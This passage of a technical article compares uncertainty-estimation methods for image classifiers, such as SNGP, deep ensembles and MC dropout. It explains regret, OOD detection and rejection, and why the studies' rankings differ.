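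Accuracy probably explains why SNGP beat the deterministic network at finding mistakes but not at rejection. The accuracy that remains after rejection depends on how many mistakes a network makes, but the AUROC for finding mistakes does not. Ashukha and colleagues had warned against comparing such AUROCs between models for this reason. The gap was larger for evidential deep learning, in which one network predicts a distribution over class probabilities. It ranked first at finding mistakes and eleventh at rejection, which Mucsányi and colleagues attribute to its lower accuracy.

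The benchmark may slightly favor methods that produce several predictions per image. The researchers tried fourteen ways of turning those predictions into one uncertainty score and reported the best, but there are fewer ways to compute a score from a single fixed prediction.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Hofman and colleagues ran a similar rejection test on ImageNet, also with ResNet-50 but with three runs per method. They scored inputs by total uncertainty, which for ensembles, MC dropout and SNGP is the entropy of the averaged prediction. They found the single network highly competitive. Some methods beat it, but evidential methods were consistently worse.

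Part of the reason is that this measure leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a network has accuracy A and ranks its predictions perfectly, so that every correct one is more certain than every wrong one. It makes no mistakes while the system accepts a share of up to A of the images. If the system accepts a larger share κ, the accuracy on the accepted images is A/κ. The average over all shares is then

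area = A + A × ln(1/A)

Raising accuracy from 78.5% to 80% increases the area by less than 0.4 percentage points, from 0.975 to 0.979 after rounding. With a random ranking, the area equals the accuracy, so it would rise by the full 1.5 points. With a good ranking, the area therefore reflects little of the accuracy that an ensemble adds, because the system rejects many of the images on which the ensemble would have been right and the single network wrong.

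A user who can send half of all images for human review may therefore gain little from running ten networks. The area gives equal weight to every rejection rate, including rates of 80 or 90% that are too high for most applications. If the system has to label nearly every image, the ensemble's accuracy therefore matters more than the area suggests.

### Far-OOD detection and the settings behind it

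The single network did worse when Hofman and colleagues tested it on far-OOD images. Following OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark for OOD detection, they used photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and photographs from the Textures collection. The deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat the single network in AUROC averaged over the two sets. For near-OOD images, they used SSB-hard and NINCO, whose pictures resemble ImageNet's but show other classes.

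The ensemble improved far-OOD detection even though it was probably weaker than a full deep ensemble. Hofman and colleagues write that when they start from a pretrained network, the ten members differ only because of randomness in training. Several other methods in their ImageNet benchmark started from pretrained weights, so the ensemble very likely did too. Members that start from the same weights may be less diverse.

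For OOD detection, Hofman and colleagues used only the part of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. For ensembles, MC dropout and SNGP, they measured this as mutual information, the disagreement score from the driving tests. A deterministic network makes only one prediction, so its mutual information is always zero and it needs a different score. The comparison therefore reflects differences between scores as well as between methods.

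MC dropout used 100 forward passes and a dropout rate of 0.5, higher than the 0.2 to 0.35 that Zhang and colleagues found best. A higher rate makes the predictions vary more between passes but also makes each prediction less accurate.

The library's SNGP draws 100 sets of logits from the output layer. It uses 1,024 random features and a spectral norm bound of 6.0, like the original. The main difference on ImageNet is the standard deviation of the random matrix W, which is 0.05 instead of 1. This changes the kernel to

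k(hᵢ, hⱼ) = exp(−0.05² × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2)

With a standard deviation of 1, two inputs whose features are 3 apart have a correlation of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.05, their correlation is 0.99, and it falls to 0.01 only at a distance of about 60. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so distances between images are larger than in a small network and a wider kernel makes sense. But if the kernel is too wide for those distances, the Gaussian process will treat unfamiliar images as similar to the training images. The best width depends on the scale of the features, which differs between networks, so a poorly chosen width can make SNGP perform badly even if the method is sound.

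Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, so their results show what a user gets without tuning. Mucsányi and colleagues searched for new settings, which is a better test of what each method can do.

### Replacing SNGP's sampled logits

Sampling logits adds noise and takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid it by replacing the softmax. In one version of their method, each class gets its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores are then divided by their sum:

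p(class c | x) ≈ s_c / (s₁ + … + s_K), with s_c = sigmoid( μ_c / √(1 + (π/8) var_c) )

Here μ_c and var_c are the mean and variance of the logit for class c, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose three classes have mean logits of 4, −4 and −4. If every variance is 0, the scores are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.018, so the first class has a probability of 0.965. If every variance is 10, the scores are 0.858, 0.142 and 0.142, and its probability falls to 0.752.

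The formula uses a standard estimate for the average sigmoid of a normally distributed logit, and it approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. The second approximation would be exact if the sum of the scores were constant, and the researchers prove that its error shrinks as the variance of the sum decreases.

They tested the idea with SNGP and two other methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and report better uncertainty estimates than with softmax sampling. The new output also comes with a different training loss, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a benchmark that samples SNGP's logits through a softmax, as Hofman and colleagues do, may understate how well SNGP can perform.

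### Regret, the avoidable part of the error

Researchers often use OOD detection to test how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Paplhám and colleagues argue that common measures of it, such as mutual information, actually estimate regret, which is how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one for the same input.

If the score is the log loss, the expected error on an input splits into two parts:

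expected error = entropy of the true probabilities + regret

Suppose that 90% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, and that the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Its expected log loss is 0.62. A network that gave 0.9 would still have an expected loss of 0.33, because people disagree about the picture. The remaining 0.29 is the regret, which better training could remove.

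Regret depends on how the error is scored. In this example it is 0.245 with the Brier score but zero if only the predicted class counts, because the network still chooses "cat". Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with datasets in which several people had labeled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

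### Why each task needs a different score

An OOD detector should catch as many OOD images as possible for a given number of false alarms. Suppose indoor scenes make up 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the OOD images, while street scenes make up 10% of the familiar images and 20% of the OOD images. Flagging either kind causes the same number of false alarms, but flagging indoor scenes catches twice as many OOD images. The best detector therefore ranks inputs by the ratio of their OOD share to their familiar share, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

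A system that can reject inputs has to accept a certain share of them with as few errors as possible, so it should reject those with the highest expected error. If the aim is to avoid only unnecessary errors, it should reject those with the highest regret. Each of the three images below would come first on one of these lists. The first two rows follow an example by Paplhám and colleagues.

| Image | How common in the OOD source, relative to the familiar one | Expected log loss | Regret |
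|---|---|---|---|
| People are split evenly between cat and dog, and so is the network | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Everyone sees a cat, and the network gives "cat" 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everyone sees a cat, drawn in an unusual style, and the network gives "cat" 0.99 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An OOD detector should flag the drawing. A system meant to avoid errors should reject the first image, and one meant to avoid unnecessary errors should reject the second. No single score can do all three, so the best method on one task can do worse than others on another, even if it perfectly estimates the quantity it is designed to estimate.

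Paplhám and colleagues confirmed this in a one-dimensional regression problem where they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. For each task, they used the best score to select 20% of the inputs. The overlap between the inputs selected for high expected error and those selected for high regret was 0.26, measured as the number in both groups divided by the number in either. The overlap between the inputs selected for high expected error and those selected for OOD detection was at most 0.01.

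Rejection by error and rejection by regret are closely related, however. Suppose an operator wants to accept as many inputs as possible while limiting both. Let a be the price of one unit of expected error and b the price of one unit of regret. Writing N for the part of the error that noise makes unavoidable and E for the regret, accepting an input costs

a × (N + E) + b × E = a × N + (a + b) × E

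The operator should accept the input if this cost is below a threshold. Dividing the cost by 2a + b gives (1 − λ)N + λE, where λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). If only the total error matters, b is 0 and λ is 1/2, so N and E count equally. If only regret matters, a is 0 and λ is 1. Paplhám and colleagues prove that every optimal rule has this form with λ between 1/2 and 1.

### How the tasks rank fourteen methods

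On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with three seeds per method and ranked the fourteen methods separately for each task. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Correlation on CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|
| Regret, two different seeds | 0.93 |
| Regret and rejection by expected error | 0.96 |
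| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 |
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |

The first row shows that chance differences between training runs can't explain the low values in the last two. But with only fourteen methods, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the true relationship could be moderate. The measured correlation was higher with other error measures on CIFAR-10H (0.22 to 0.53) and on a dataset in which networks guess people's apparent age (0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD).

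Regret, the avoidable part of the expected error, ranks methods much as expected error does when it makes up most of that error. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the error. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of plant images, its share was 59% when the researchers trained on one label per image, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. Training on the full spread of human labels reduced the share to 23% and the correlation to 0.25. Better training can therefore make the two rankings differ even when they look the same on a standard benchmark.

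Active learning, where a system chooses which unlabeled images people should label next, also gave a different ranking from regret, with a correlation of 0.18 between the two on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues also tried choosing images by their true regret, which was possible only because they had human labels for all of them. On seven smaller image datasets, this was usually no better than choosing at random, and ordinary scores such as entropy generally did better. Poor estimates of regret can't explain this, since the test used the true value. An image with high regret may be so unusual that training on its label does little to help the network classify other images.

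Hofman and colleagues found that an ensemble's success at active learning can have little to do with its uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat a single network that chose training images by the gap between its two largest probabilities. But ensembles trained on randomly chosen images matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from better predictions.

### The four methods when noise and regret both matter

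Paplhám and colleagues score each method by its Pareto gap, which measures how far the method falls short of the best possible trade-offs between the share of inputs accepted, the error and the regret. A gap of 0 is optimal, and a gap of 1 corresponds to a random order. Each method may combine its estimates of noise and regret using the weights that work best on the test data. The table omits the three datasets on which the regret rankings from two seeds did not agree reliably. The study does not include a plain deterministic network.

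| Dataset | MC dropout, rate 0.1 | MC dropout, rate 0.5 | Deep ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Benthic | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| MiceBone | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Pig | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Treeversity#1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Apparent age | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

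On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble, SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty tied for fourth place, and both versions of MC dropout tied for eleventh. Evidential deep learning came first by a wide margin of 0.06, although Hofman and colleagues found evidential methods among the worst on ImageNet.

The deep ensemble did better than MC dropout and SNGP on each of the next five datasets, where the networks started from ImageNet weights. SNGP was the worst method on Pig and tied for worst on Treeversity#6, the two datasets on which noise and regret differ most clearly. SNGP's variance reflects distance from the training data, which may predict regret poorly when the network handles some unusual images well.

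Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 had no consistent effect on the gap, which narrowed from 0.32 to 0.26 on Treeversity#6 but widened from 0.22 to 0.25 on Benthic. A benchmark that tests only one rate can therefore make MC dropout look better or worse than it is.

### Can a method separate noise from lack of knowledge?

Entropy-based formulas split a method's total uncertainty into noise, measured by the average entropy of its predictions, and lack of knowledge, measured by mutual information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that the two parts rank images almost identically. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts was 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods that allow the split, including MC dropout, deep ensembles and SNGP. On CIFAR-10, with the same Wide ResNet-28-10 that SNGP's developers used, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. The researchers conclude that the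 formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too. A network tends to make avoidable errors on pictures that people find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H the true noise and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87, so a method with perfect estimates would fail a test that requires a low correlation. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. Their estimate relies on the networks' uncertainty for one of the two quantities, whereas Paplhám and colleagues compared the network's predictions with human labels.

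The objection weakens the argument from correlation, especially on CIFAR-10, but not the conclusion. If a method's two estimates contained different information, combining them should help most where noise and regret differ. The best combination reduced the typical method's Pareto gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, compared with its best single estimate. For SNGP, it reduced the gap by 4% and 2%.

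### Differences from the SNGP developers' tests

In the 2022 tests by SNGP's developers, SNGP beat the deep ensemble at far-OOD detection on CIFAR and matched its calibration on ImageNet. In the 2024 benchmark, it trailed both the ensemble and MC dropout on all four ImageNet tasks, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | SNGP's developers, 2022 | Mucsányi and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues | Paplhám and colleagues |
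|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | The same two | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
| SNGP's settings | Kernel amplitude fitted on held-out data | Searched on validation data | Mostly from the original paper | From the *probly* library |
| Score for OOD detection | Confidence | Best of up to fourteen | Mutual information | Each method's estimate of regret |
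| OOD images | SVHN and the other CIFAR set | Corrupted ImageNet images | Four other photograph collections | CIFAR-100 and far-OOD sets |
| Runs | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The best-tested explanation for the differing rankings is that the comparisons evaluate different tasks. Paplhám and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the evaluation task, and the ranking of methods changed. A method can therefore be good at detecting out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers, but poor at detecting misclassifications, and both results can be correct.

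There is also direct evidence that the choice of score affects OOD detection results. Mucsányi and colleagues applied many scores to the same networks and found that those based on disagreement, which in theory suit OOD detection, were often not the best at it. SNGP's developers had also raised its AUROC on SVHN by changing only the score. Hofman and colleagues use a disagreement score for SNGP, which may put SNGP at a disadvantage.

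The number of runs is a less likely cause, at least on CIFAR-10H, where two seeds gave nearly the same ranking. It could still matter for methods with almost equal scores.

The effects of architecture, pretraining and SNGP's settings are harder to judge because the studies differ in all three and in other ways too. Pretraining might matter because spectral normalization is then applied to weights learned without it. A direct test would train SNGP on ImageNet from both random and pretrained weights, with several kernel widths, and score every version the same way.
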